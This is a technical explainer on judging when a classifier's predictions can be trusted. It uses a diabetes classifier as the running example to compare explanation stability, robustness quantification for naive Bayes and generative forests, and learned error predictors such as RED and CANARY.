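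Whether contradiction marks wrong predictions remains untested. The formula doesn't use the true diagnoses. Bobek and Mozolewski compared the rules' combined vote with the true classes, and its F1 score, which here is essentially accuracy, rose by only 0.12% on average after narrowing. Narrowing therefore did little harm to the rules as a set, but the comparison doesn't show whether the patients with contradictory rules were the ones the classifier got wrong. Narrowing a rule also doesn't change the classifier, so it can't correct a wrong prediction.

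A weak link is likely, because rules contradict each other only when nearby patients have different predicted classes, and such patients tend to be near a decision boundary. Comparing the score with the maximum class probability would be a useful test, as it would be for LINDA-BN's rules.

Contradictions with outside knowledge may be more informative. In a second experiment, Bobek and Mozolewski added experts' rules about the operating states of a coal-cutting machine and narrowed only the learned rules that conflicted with them. The contradiction score fell by 69%, and the rules' F1 score rose by 15%. The experts' rules contained information about the true states that didn't come from the classifier.

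### Acting on an unstable explanation

A clinician with an unstable explanation can first rerun it with more copies or a larger background sample. If the explanation becomes stable, the problem was sampling error. If it stays unstable, or if the linear fit is poor, she shouldn't use it to tell the patient why the program gave its answer or to choose which measurement to repeat. Even then, she has no reason to change her estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right.

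Rejecting the prediction along with the explanation could discard many correct predictions without making the rest more accurate. Suppose that 31% of explanations are unstable, and that instability is unrelated to errors. For every 100 predictions of the diabetes classifier, rejecting those with unstable explanations would discard about 23 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and the accuracy of the remaining 69 would still be 74%.

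The most plausible link between unstable explanations and wrong predictions is a shortage of training data, which could cause both. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) measured the resulting uncertainty by how much the trees of a random forest disagree. They then added noise to the inputs and called an explanation stable if its ranking of features stayed largely the same. Keeping only the half of cases with the least disagreement raised the share of stable explanations from about 81% to 99.6% on a dataset of beans, but only from about 64% to 73.5% on wine. They didn't measure whether the cases with unstable explanations also had more wrong predictions.

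The relationship may not hold for other kinds of data or other measures of explanation quality. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) studied text classifiers and found that greater uncertainty was associated with less plausible explanations on one dataset and more plausible ones on two others.

Even where the relationship holds, the clinician could measure the disagreement among trees directly, which usually takes far less computation than producing an explanation. She could also check whether the patient's record resembles the training data. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) argues that explanations for inputs unlike the training data lack support. An unfamiliar record is also a reason to doubt the prediction, even if the explanation is stable.

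## How far a probabilistic model can change before its prediction flips

When training data are scarce, or the patients have changed since training, some of a model's probabilities are wrong. Estimating how wrong they are requires correctly labelled cases from the clinic where the model is now used, and these are usually missing. Robustness quantification avoids the problem by measuring how wrong the model could be and still predict the same class. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) named the approach and set it out in general form in *Robustness quantification*. The approach changes the model and keeps the patient's record fixed, which is the reverse of what LINDA-BN does.

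### Contaminating the whole model

The original method needs a generative classifier, which has a joint probability p(c, f) for every combination of a class c and a record f. It predicts the class with the highest joint probability. To alter the model, mix it with some other distribution p*:

(1 − ε)p + εp*

The set of all such mixtures, for every possible p*, is the *ε-contamination* of p. (This ε is unrelated to the one in LINDA-BN.) When ε is 0.05, 95% of the model stays the same and the other 5% can be anything. A prediction's robustness is the smallest ε at which some mixture no longer clearly favours the predicted class.

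The worst possible p* puts all its probability on this patient's record combined with the runner-up class. Let Δ be the gap between the two largest joint probabilities. Mixing shrinks the gap to (1 − ε)Δ and adds ε to the runner-up, so the two classes tie when (1 − ε)Δ = ε. Solving for ε gives the global measure:

Δ / (1 + Δ)

It can't exceed one half, because Δ is at most 1. A joint probability is the probability of the record times the probability of the class given the record, so

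Δ = p(f) × (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest classes for this patient. The global measure therefore depends on how common the record is as well as on the classifier's confidence. Suppose 10% of patients share Patient G's record and the classifier gives her a 60% probability of diabetes. Her Δ is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. Patient H's record occurs in 0.1% of patients and her probability is 99%, so her Δ is 0.00098. Patient H scores about a twentieth of what Patient G does, although with calibrated probabilities her prediction is 40 times less likely to be wrong.

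Giving rare records low scores makes some sense, since the classifier learned from few patients like them, but a rare record can also be easy to classify. The measure breaks down with continuous features. Any exact record then has probability zero, and Lassance and De Bock (2026) note in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* that the robustness is typically zero too.

### Contaminating each table

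A naive Bayes classifier is a Bayesian network in which the class is the only parent of every feature. The joint probability is p(c) × p(f₁|c) × … × p(f_N|c). Detavernier and De Bock's local measure contaminates each of these tables separately, all by the same ε, so every altered model is still a naive Bayes classifier. In the worst case, each factor for the predicted class falls to (1 − ε) times its value, and each factor q for the rival class rises to (1 − ε)q + ε. Writing t for ε/(1 − ε), the rival c′ draws level with the predicted class ĉ when

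(p(c′) + t) × (p(f₁|c′) + t) × … × (p(f_N|c′) + t) = p(ĉ, f)

The left side increases with t, so a program can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

In an invented example, 30% of patients have diabetes. High glucose occurs in 80% of patients with diabetes and 20% of healthy patients. High body mass index occurs in 60% of patients with diabetes and 30% of healthy patients. A patient with both then mentions a rare symptom that occurs in 2% of people with diabetes and 0.2% of healthy people.

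| | Before the symptom | With the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 77% | 97% |
| Local robustness | 0.139 | 0.042 |
| Global robustness | 0.093 | 0.003 |

The symptom makes the classifier more confident but its prediction less robust. The global robustness measure falls by a factor of more than 30 and the local one by a factor of about three. With 1,000 training patients, the two rates for the symptom would come from about six people with diabetes and one or two healthy people, so a slightly different sample could have changed them a lot. The class probability doesn't show this sensitivity, which is the best argument for measuring robustness.

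Neither measure accounts for the amount of training data. If the same rates came from a million patients, the symptom would be reliable evidence, but both scores would stay the same. Robustness measures how much error in the model it would take to flip a prediction, and someone still has to judge how much error is likely.

### Generative forests

Naive Bayes is a simple model, and the assumption that features are independent within each class is often false. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, is usually more accurate on tables of data, but it has no joint distribution to contaminate. Correia, Peharz and de Campos, in *Joints in Random Forests*, showed how to add one to a trained tree:

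1. Send the training cases down the tree again.
2. At each branching, record the fraction of cases that go each way. These fractions become weights.
3. At each leaf, fit a simple distribution of the class and the features to the cases that end up there.

The joint probability of a record and a class is the product of the weights on the path to the record's leaf and the leaf's own probability for that record and class. In an example from the paper, 80 of 100 training cases take one branch at the first question, and 40 of those reach a leaf with 30 cases of class 1 and 10 of class 0. The path's probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the probability of class 1 within the leaf is 0.75.

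If every leaf treats the class as independent of the features, the new tree gives the same class probabilities as the old one. Averaging those probabilities over the trees reproduces the random forest. But measuring robustness requires a single joint distribution for the whole forest, so *Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos, 2020) averages the trees' joint distributions instead. This gives more weight to trees in which the record is more probable, so the result can differ from the random forest's prediction.

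Researchers measured robustness as the largest ε by which they could contaminate all the weights and leaf distributions at once without changing the prediction. On 12 public datasets, predictions with higher robustness were more often right. They also kept the probability of the record, p(x), as a separate signal. A handwritten 9 with an incomplete circle is a common shape that is hard to tell from a 4, so it has a high p(x) and low robustness. A badly misshapen digit can have a low p(x) and high robustness, and they advise against trusting the model's confidence in that case. The global measure multiplies these two kinds of information together, so it can't separate them.

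When forests were trained on one colour of wine, p(x) separated the other colour from the familiar one with an AUROC of 98%, whichever colour was used for training. An ordinary forest's maximum class probability gave an AUROC of 49% for one training colour and 78% for the other.

### The comparison on 14 datasets

In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock compared the two robustness measures with six measures of uncertainty. Three came from a single model: the maximum class probability, the gap between the top two class probabilities, and the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The other three came from ten copies of the classifier, each retrained on a random resample of the training data. They used 14 datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection, and removed all continuous features. They scored each measure by AU-ARC, the average accuracy over all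 rejection rates.

Local robustness had the highest score on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests. A few rows show the range:

| Dataset and classifier | Maximum class probability | Best of the six uncertainty measures | Local robustness | Global robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance in Portuguese, generative forest | 0.798 | 0.939 | 0.946 | 0.923 |
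| Breast cancer, naive Bayes | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Adult (census data), naive Bayes | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.889 | 0.747 |
| SPECT (heart scans), naive Bayes | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.892 | 0.574 |

Counting wins somewhat overstates how well the local measure performs. With naive Bayes, it beat the maximum class probability on 8 of the 14 datasets, but its losses were larger than its gains, so its average was slightly lower (0.887 against 0.893). Some wins also depended on how the data were split. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, had already tested naive Bayes on the same datasets. Four of the six wins in March also appear in those earlier results, but on breast cancer and lymphography the uncertainty measures had done better.

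The local robustness measure has a much clearer advantage with generative forests, where it beat the maximum class probability on 12 of the 14 datasets and averaged 0.896 against 0.847. Part of the reason is that the forests' class probabilities are a weak baseline. Correia and colleagues grow the trees until most leaves contain a single class, which tends to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. The measures from retrained copies came much closer to the local measure, averaging up to 0.886.

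The global measure did poorly, and on the heart scans it did worse than rejecting cases at random would have. The classifier must have been right at least 70% of the time there, because otherwise even a perfect ordering could not have reached the best measure's 0.951. Random rejection would therefore have scored at least 0.70, but the global measure scored 0.574. Many of the rare records were probably easy to classify, so the measure rejected correct predictions first. A large number of features doesn't fully explain the failures, because the measure did well on the student data, with 29 features, and badly on Adult, with seven.

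The global measure had looked better in the first study, where Detavernier and De Bock generated artificial data with three classes and four features. It performed best in the hardest setting, with 25 training cases and a strong distribution shift. But for each feature, most cases in a class had the same value. Common records were therefore also easy to classify, which favours a measure that multiplies by p(f).

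Robustness should help most when the learned probabilities are far from the truth. To test this on the real datasets, Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and replaced each training feature value with a wrong one 20% of the time. Averaged over seven repetitions, local robustness then had the best AU-ARC on 9 of the 14 datasets. It beat the maximum class probability on 12, up from 8, and its AU-ARC was 0.013 higher on average across all 14. It still lost on Adult and the heart scans. These results fit the theory, but random corruption is a milder test than using the model at a different hospital, where the errors would be systematic.

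### Combining robustness and uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain but robust, or the reverse, so measures of uncertainty and robustness may catch different errors. Detavernier and De Bock ranked the cases by each measure and took a weighted average of the two ranks, choosing the weight on the training data.

The combination reportedly won in most cases, but this count includes ties in which the chosen weight was 0 or 1, making the combination identical to one of its parts. With naive Bayes, the combination beat both parts on 8 of 14 datasets for the global measure and on 4 for the local one. With generative forests, it beat both on only 1 and 2 datasets, respectively. The global measure is a poor signal alone but useful as a second signal, probably because it reflects how rare the record is, which the class probabilities leave out.

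Choosing the weight is also difficult. On the Portuguese student data with naive Bayes, the weight chosen from the training data used uncertainty alone and scored 0.931, but robustness alone would have scored 0.944.

AU-ARC, which averages accuracy over all rejection rates, can understate a gain that matters in practice. In the 2025 comparison, combining the two kinds of measure raised AU-ARC on the breast cancer data only from 0.9968 to 0.9978. But Detavernier and De Bock found that the combination cut the remaining errors by more than half when the least reliable 10% of cases were removed.

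### A measure for any classifier with probabilities

Lassance and De Bock extended the idea to classifiers that have no joint distribution, such as ordinary random forests. They replaced ε-contamination with a distance based on odds. For two distributions P and Q, let L be the ratio of Q's probability to P's for each combination of class and record. The distance between them is 1 minus the smallest L divided by the largest. With this distance, the robustness of a prediction is

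(p₁ − p₂) / p₁

The probability of the record cancels out, so only the class probabilities matter. The name "constant odds ratio" comes from the type of perturbation this distance produces.

If the distance between the learned distribution and the true one is less than the robustness of a prediction, both distributions are guaranteed to predict the same class for that patient. That class is the most common diagnosis among patients with the same record, so it can still be wrong for this one.

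In practice, nobody knows the distance to the true distribution, and a small difference in one part of the data can make that distance large. A two-class prediction with a probability of 90% has a robustness of 0.89, which allows L to vary by a factor of 9. Suppose one type of record is five times as common at a new clinic as in the training data and another type is half as common. L then varies by a factor of at least 10, so the guarantee no longer applies, even if the rate of diabetes for each type of record is unchanged.

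With two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁, and the formula becomes

2 − 1/p₁

The measure rises whenever p₁ rises, so it ranks patients in the same order as the maximum class probability. For the diabetes classifier, it would therefore flag the same patients and produce the same accuracy-rejection curve as this baseline, adding a new interpretation but no new signal.

With more than two classes, the more robust prediction can be the one more likely to be wrong. If the probabilities are 50%, 49% and 1%, the robustness is 0.02. If one class has 40% and six others have 10% each, the robustness is 0.75, and the prediction would stay the same despite large errors in the model. But if the probabilities are calibrated, the second prediction is wrong 60% of the time and the first only 50%.

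Lassance and De Bock warn that the measure may favour overconfident predictions, in which the model gives one class a high probability that the data don't support. They recommend calibrating the model and checking its overall performance first. With two classes, a correction that only stretches or compresses the probabilities around 50% would change the predictions' scores but not their ranking.

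Their experiments also conflict with the March comparison, in which local robustness beat the maximum class probability almost everywhere for generative forests. On the two datasets for which they show curves, the new measure ordered a generative forest's predictions better than local robustness did, and they write that the other datasets behaved similarly. Several of their 15 datasets, including diabetes and electricity prices, have two classes, so on those the maximum class probability must have done as well as the new measure. Lassance and De Bock leave the reason for the conflict open but suggest that discrete features may play a part. Their datasets include many continuous features, which the March comparison removed.

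They also used the measure to choose between two classifiers for each case, switching to the second-best one only when its prediction was much more robust. One version of this rule was more accurate than the single best classifier on 10 of the 15 datasets and the other on 11, mostly by a fraction of a percentage point.

### Other ways to alter the tables

ε-contamination is only one way to alter a table of probabilities. In September 2026, Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, extended the local measure to any kind of neighbourhood around each table. They tested two new ones. The total variation distance limits how much probability can move from some outcomes to others, and the chi-squared divergence sums the squared changes, each divided by the original probability.

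The choice between ε-contamination and total variation matters most for small probabilities. At a setting of 0.04, ε-contamination can lower a probability of 5% only to 4.8%, but total variation can lower it to 1%. In this version of the generative forest, only the weights inside the trees change. If every tree favours the predicted class, ε-contamination below 100% can shrink the forest's support for that class but never reverse it, so all such predictions tie at the top of the ranking. Total variation separates them because it can reduce a weight to zero.

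This may explain a small difference in the results. On 11 of the UCI datasets, with ten repetitions each, total variation had the best average AU-ARC for generative forests. It scored 0.880, compared with 0.878 for ε-contamination and 0.842 for the maximum class probability. For naive Bayes, chi-squared was best, at 0.884 compared with 0.879 for the maximum class probability.

The best measure also changed with the rejection rate. When only the 10% of predictions ranked most reliable were kept, the forests reached 90.5% accuracy with total variation and 91.7% with one of the measures from retrained copies. Maximum class probability gave 81.4%, which was lower than when 75% of predictions were kept. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure because many of the differences are small. Robustness has the practical advantage of needing no retraining, whereas the strongest uncertainty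 measures required ten extra classifiers.

### Applying robustness to an imitated black box

All of these experiments used a classifier's own probabilities, or those of its retrained copies, to judge its predictions. A clinician with a surrogate wants to judge a prediction made by a different model, the black box. Robustness measures also exist for Bayesian networks, so she could compute one for LINDA-BN's network, but the score can help her judge the black box's errors only if several conditions hold.

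The surrogate must at least predict the same class as the black box for this patient. Otherwise, its robustness applies to a prediction that the black box did not make.

The surrogate's training labels are the black box's outputs, so the "true distribution" in the guarantee becomes the black box's behaviour. At best, the guarantee then shows that the surrogate and the black box agree, which the clinician can check with one query. If the black box returns only labels, the guarantee doesn't show even that, because a label alone amounts to a probability of zero for every other class. Wherever the surrogate gives another class any probability, the smallest L is therefore zero and the distance is 1, which no robustness score can exceed.

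Finally, the black box must be wrong more often on the predictions that are fragile in the surrogate. This is plausible if both models learned from the same patients, since both would have seen few examples of unusual records. It is much less plausible if the surrogate was fitted to perturbed copies. In LINDA-BN's table of copies, every combination of bins is about equally common, however rare the patient's record is in the real data.

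A random forest is the most favourable case, because someone with access to its trees and training data can build a generative forest from the same trees, with the true diagnoses in its leaves. Even then, the version with a single joint distribution may disagree with the original forest on some patients. Someone with that much access is also not really dealing with a black box.

A fair test for any other black box would be to fit a generative forest to real patient records, compute the forest's robustness wherever the two models agree, and then count the black box's errors among patients with similar maximum class probabilities. None of the Ghent studies did this.

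## Probabilistic models trained on the classifier's past errors

After using the diabetes classifier for a year, a clinic will know some patients' true diagnoses and can mark the classifier's predictions for them as right or wrong. A second model, called an error predictor, can then learn from these marks to predict whether the classifier is wrong about a given patient. It can use the same information as a surrogate, the patient's record and the classifier's output, but it learns to predict the classifier's mistakes, whereas a surrogate learns to agree with the classifier and so repeats them.

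This matters most for errors far from the boundary. In the earlier example of a classifier that switches to "diabetes" at a scaled glucose of 0.40 instead of 0.60, the label share caught only half of the errors. An error predictor trained on data from enough labelled patients could learn that "diabetes" is wrong throughout the band between those two values.

### How RED corrects the stated confidence

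Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, built an error predictor called RED (Residual-based Error Detection). It starts from the maximum class probability and learns how to correct it:

1. Give each labelled case a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong.
2. Subtract the maximum class probability from the target. The difference is the residual. If the classifier was 92% confident, the residual is 0.08 when it was right and −0.92 when it was wrong.
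3. Fit a Gaussian process to the residuals.
4. For a new patient, predict the residual and add it to her maximum class probability. The sum is her detection score.

Like GPEC, RED uses a Gaussian process to predict from similar known cases, but its measure of similarity (the kernel) is a sum of two parts:

k = k_in(x, x′) + k_out(p, p′)

Here x and x′ are two patients' records, and p and p′ are the lists of class probabilities that the classifier gave them. For a new patient, the predicted residual and its variance are

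r̂ = k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹r

V = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*

where k* and K contain similarities as in GPEC's formula, r lists the labelled patients' residuals, and σₙ² is the noise variance. RED tunes the kernel and the noise to make the observed residuals as probable as possible.

In an invented example, the classifier predicts diabetes for a patient with a probability of 0.92. It gave the same probabilities to ten earlier patients with nearly the same record, and it was right about five of them. Their average residual is (5 × 0.08 − 5 × 0.92)/10, or −0.42. The kernel value is 0.1 for any two of these patients, the noise variance is 0.2, and all other patients are too different to affect the prediction. The formula then multiplies the average by (10 × 0.1)/(10 × 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.83, so the predicted residual is −0.35. The patient's detection score is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. The variance is 0.017,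 so the standard deviation is 0.13.

The same calculation with other numbers of similar patients, half of them wrongly classified, shows how RED treats scarce evidence:

| Similar labelled patients | Predicted residual | Detection score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 2 | −0.21 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 10 | −0.35 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 100 | −0.41 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

When there are no similar patients, RED leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged but reports a large variance. As the number of similar patients grows, the score approaches the share of predictions for them that were right, which is one half. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the score, so a small standard deviation doesn't make the prediction safe. The score isn't strictly a probability, because adding a positive residual can push it above 1.

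RED can give different scores to two patients with the same stated confidence of 0.92, which changes the order in which a clinician would check them. Ordinary recalibration could not do this, because it would replace every 0.92 with the same number, such as 0.80.

If RED's kernel adds one part for the patient's record and one for the class probabilities, a patient with an unfamiliar record but familiar class probabilities still gets the correction learned from other patients with those probabilities. With two classes, most probabilities will be familiar. Qiu and Miikkulainen are therefore only partly right, for this kernel, that the correction is close to zero for a case far from the training data and that RED carries almost no risk as a result.

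### The test on 125 datasets

Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with seven other scores on 125 public UCI datasets, training a neural network ten times on each. Among those seven, Trust Score and ConfidNet were the best-known scores designed for error detection.

Trust Score, from 2018, uses the true classes of the training cases but not the classifier's mistakes. It ignores outlying training cases and divides the patient's distance from the nearest class other than the predicted one by her distance from the predicted class. If the nearest patient with diabetes is 0.2 away and the nearest healthy one is 0.5 away, a prediction of "diabetes" scores 2.5 and a prediction of "healthy" scores 0.4.

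ConfidNet (2019) is a second neural network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class. When the classifier gives diabetes a probability of 0.92, ConfidNet's training target is 0.92 if the patient has diabetes and 0.08 if she doesn't.

The table gives each score's mean rank, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). Average precision is the precision of the flags averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the errors. The last two columns count the datasets on which RED was significantly better, not significantly different, and significantly worse.

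| Score | Mean rank, average precision | Mean rank, AUROC | RED better / no difference / worse, average precision | RED better / no difference / worse, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 1.39 | 1.65 | – | – |
| Maximum class probability | 2.93 | 2.80 | 87 / 35 / 0 | 61 / 60 / 1 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 3.47 | 3.26 | 74 / 47 / 1 | 52 / 69 / 1 |
| Trust Score | 3.92 | 3.76 | 53 / 44 / 16 | 59 / 37 / 17 |
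| Introspection-Net | 5.34 | 5.71 | 93 / 29 / 0 | 101 / 21 / 0 |
| ConfidNet | 6.13 | 5.97 | 100 / 22 / 0 | 109 / 13 / 0 |
| DNGO | 6.19 | 6.57 | 92 / 17 / 0 | 98 / 11 / 0 |
| SVGP | 6.59 | 6.24 | 98 / 23 / 1 | 102 / 19 / 1 |

RED almost never did worse than the maximum class probability, but its AUROC was clearly better on only half of the datasets. Trust Score was the least consistent method, beating RED on 16 or 17 datasets and coming last on some others.

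ConfidNet and Introspection-Net, which predicts correctness from the classifier's raw class scores, both ranked well below the maximum class probability. Learning from errors can therefore produce a worse signal than the one the classifier already provides. SVGP, a Gaussian process without RED's residual step, ranked last on average precision. RED's advantage seems to come largely from starting with the classifier's confidence and adjusting it only where there is evidence to do so.

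On three image networks, RED's average precision was 49.9%, 52.5% and 73.4%, compared with 47.1%, 48.8% and 71.8% for the maximum class probability. Trust Score came within 1.4 percentage points of RED on all three. When the classifier's probabilities were averaged over 100 randomised passes through the network (Monte Carlo dropout), RED had a higher AUROC than the entropy of those probabilities on 42 datasets and a lower one on 6, with no significant difference on 74.

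RED's variance can also help distinguish artificial records from real ones. Qiu and Miikkulainen added two kinds of artificial record to the test sets. The first were random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real features. The variance separated these from real records better than the maximum class probability did on 101 of the 125 datasets, and worse on 9. The second were training records with tiny changes that made the classifier wrong with the highest possible confidence. The variance separated these better on 122 datasets and worse on none, because the changes had made the maximum class probability useless.

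A clinician could use the score and the variance together. A low score with a low variance means that the classifier has often been wrong about patients like this one, so another diagnostic test makes sense. A high variance means that RED's training data included few such patients, so she should first check the record for mistakes and consider whether the classifier suits this patient. But the results on random records probably overstate how well this would work, because independent random features produce combinations that no patient has. In a more realistic test, a network trained on animals and vehicles was shown photographs of house numbers, and the variance reached an average precision of 86.3%, compared with 83.0% for the maximum class probability.

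### Error detection in 2025 and 2026

An error predictor can help only if the classifier's confidence fails to rank some predictions by how likely they are to be correct. Suppose a classifier gives 200 patients a probability of 80% and is right about 160 of them, so it is calibrated for this group. If it is right about 95 of the 100 younger patients and 65 of the 100 older ones, an error predictor that uses age can assign the older patients a higher risk of error. Keeping only the predictions for younger patients then raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. If the classifier is equally accurate at every age and no other feature separates its errors, an error predictor cannot identify which predictions are more likely to be wrong.

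*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier's accuracy-rejection curve with the ideal one, in which every wrong prediction is rejected first. It divides the shortfall into parts caused by overlap between the classes, a classifier too simple for the task, wrong ordering of the predictions, small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Recalibration that preserves the order of the predictions can't change the curve. On a 100-class image task, temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, made the probabilities much better calibrated but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most.

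They also show that the size of the ordering problem corresponds to how much better a second model can predict the classifier's mistakes than the classifier's own confidence does. Training an error predictor is therefore a useful check even if nobody deploys it. If the predictor can't beat the maximum class probability on new cases, either the ordering is already about as good as the data allow or the predictor had too few errors to learn from.

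Recent comparisons mostly confirm that the baseline is hard to beat. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 20 detectors on five image networks, each under 77 kinds of distribution shift, including blur, drawings and naturally difficult photographs. Trust Score matched or beat the maximum class probability on AUROC in only 17 of the 385 combinations of network and shift. At worst, its AUROC was 13 percentage points lower. They did not test RED or ConfidNet, so there is no equally recent result for those methods.

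Shin and Kim explain why such detectors help less than expected. Comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class, rather than all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the comparison was the only signal. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the comparison with the maximum class probability, because the classifier's confidence already reflected most of the same information.

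Their own detector, CANARY, tries to use what is left. It stores the internal features of training images that the network classified correctly and removes the 512 directions in which those features vary most. It then measures how far a new image lies from stored images of its predicted class, and combines that distance with the maximum class probability. CANARY matched or beat the baseline on AUROC in 379 of the 385 combinations. The average gains were small, however:

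| Network | Maximum class probability | Trust Score | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.3% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% | 80.7% | 84.1% |

The gains tended to be larger for networks whose maximum class probability was a poorer signal to begin with.

Adding a signal can also make error prediction worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) fitted a logistic regression to predict the errors of an image classifier that was 92.9% accurate. With the maximum class probability and the entropy as inputs, the regression reached an AUROC of 92.4%, about the same as either input alone. Adding a simple measure of distance from the predicted class lowered the AUROC to 88.1%. The regression was fitted to only 1,000 labelled images, 76 of them errors, and it maximises the likelihood of the labels, not the quality of the ranking. This was one network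 trained once, so the size of the drop may not be typical. But the result fits a broader pattern. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites earlier evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones, and a medical imaging benchmark in which no score was best across all settings.

### Explanations as inputs to an error predictor

An error predictor might learn which explanations tend to accompany errors, even though an explanation on its own can't show that a prediction is wrong. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested this on a language model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained the model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied it to three other datasets without retraining. One was SQuAD with a misleading sentence added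 to each passage. The others were TriviaQA, which uses text from the web, and HotpotQA, where many questions need several steps of reasoning.

Their error predictor works as follows:

1. Mask different words of the question and passage, record how the model's output changes, and use LIME or SHAP to give each word a weight.
2. Label each word by its part of speech and by whether it belongs to the question or the passage.
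3. Add up the weights for each label. If the only proper nouns in the question have weights of 0.20 and 0.05, the feature "proper nouns in the question" is 0.25.
4. Train a random forest on labelled cases from the new dataset to predict whether the model's answer was right.

The reasoning is that an answer is suspicious if the model largely ignored the names in the question. To isolate the effect of the explanations, Ye and Durrett trained a second random forest with the same word labels, the model's probabilities and the text lengths, but no weights from LIME or SHAP. They scored each method by the area under a curve like the accuracy-rejection curve, with partial credit for partly correct answers:

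| New dataset | Maximum class probability | No explanations, 100 labelled cases | LIME, 100 labelled cases | No explanations, 500 labelled cases | LIME, 500 labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with misleading sentences | 70.9 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 76.1 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 74.9 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

With 500 labelled cases, LIME added 6.5 points on the misleading passages but only 1.1 and 1.6 on the two natural datasets. SHAP added slightly less on all three. The gain was probably larger on the misleading passages because a model that errs because of an inserted sentence is likely to give weight to the wrong words. With 100 cases, the forest without explanations did worse than the maximum class probability on the natural datasets, while the forest with LIME still did slightly better.

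Ye and Durrett also tried two tasks with only two possible answers. In one, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the original model was right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. The forest without explanations predicted the model's correctness with 74% accuracy, and adding LIME explanations raised this to 75%. But with two possible answers, anyone who knows the model is wrong also knows the right answer, so the forest had in effect learned the task itself. The same applies to the diabetes classifier. If an error predictor finds a group of patients for whom most "diabetes" outputs are wrong, the clinic should correct the classifier for that group instead of flagging each patient.

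Someone with full access to the model could also use the 500 labelled cases to retrain it. Retraining worked much better than the LIME method on the misleading passages (92.7 compared with 83.9) and on HotpotQA (82.5 compared with 78.2), but slightly worse on TriviaQA. The LIME method is therefore most useful when the model is a black box. It also needs many queries for each answer, which can be expensive if the model's owner charges per query.

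In a follow-up, *CATfOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) point out that adding up weights by part of speech discards the meaning of the words. They also gave the random forest a numerical summary of the most heavily weighted words, and tried explanation methods that use the model's internals. The summary improved the forest's estimates of whether an answer was correct when the question-answering model had also trained on slightly altered questions. For models that were easier to judge, the weights were concentrated on fewer words.

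A much larger test on medical images found almost no benefit. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

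For each finding, they computed a heat map of the image regions that supported it, then divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the score is 1.5. Using 3,080 NIH patients who were not in the networks' training data, they fitted one error predictor on two measures of confidence and another on those measures plus this score.

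Adding the explanation score changed the AUROC for wrong findings by between −2.3 and +0.5 percentage points across the two networks and three sites. The confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 1.1 points in every case. The largest drop was in Hanoi. At the NIH, among findings with similar confidence, those with more heat inside the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the error predictor learned to assign them a higher risk of error. In Hanoi, such findings from the same network were less often wrong. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the two sites, so the change was not due to the type of heat map. Much of it probably came from the mix of diseases, since the networks reported different findings at each hospital and some findings are wrong more often than others.

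The two results can be reconciled. Ye and Durrett used many features and labelled cases from the new dataset, and still gained only one or two points on natural data. Chapagai and colleagues used one feature and labels from the old hospital. When they refitted their error predictor with local labels, the explanation score improved the detection of missed findings by 3.0 and 5.2 points at Stanford and by 2.4 points for one network in Hanoi, but it still didn't improve the detection of wrong positive findings. So explanations can contain some extra information about errors, but using it requires labelled cases from the place where the classifier is now used.

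### Choosing a threshold and examining flagged cases

An error predictor produces a score, and the clinic still has to decide which scores to flag. Johnsen and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the Matthews correlation on separate data, and they build this rule into SafetyCage, a framework that works with any detector. Another common method picks the threshold that catches 95% of errors, without accounting for how many of the flags are false alarms.

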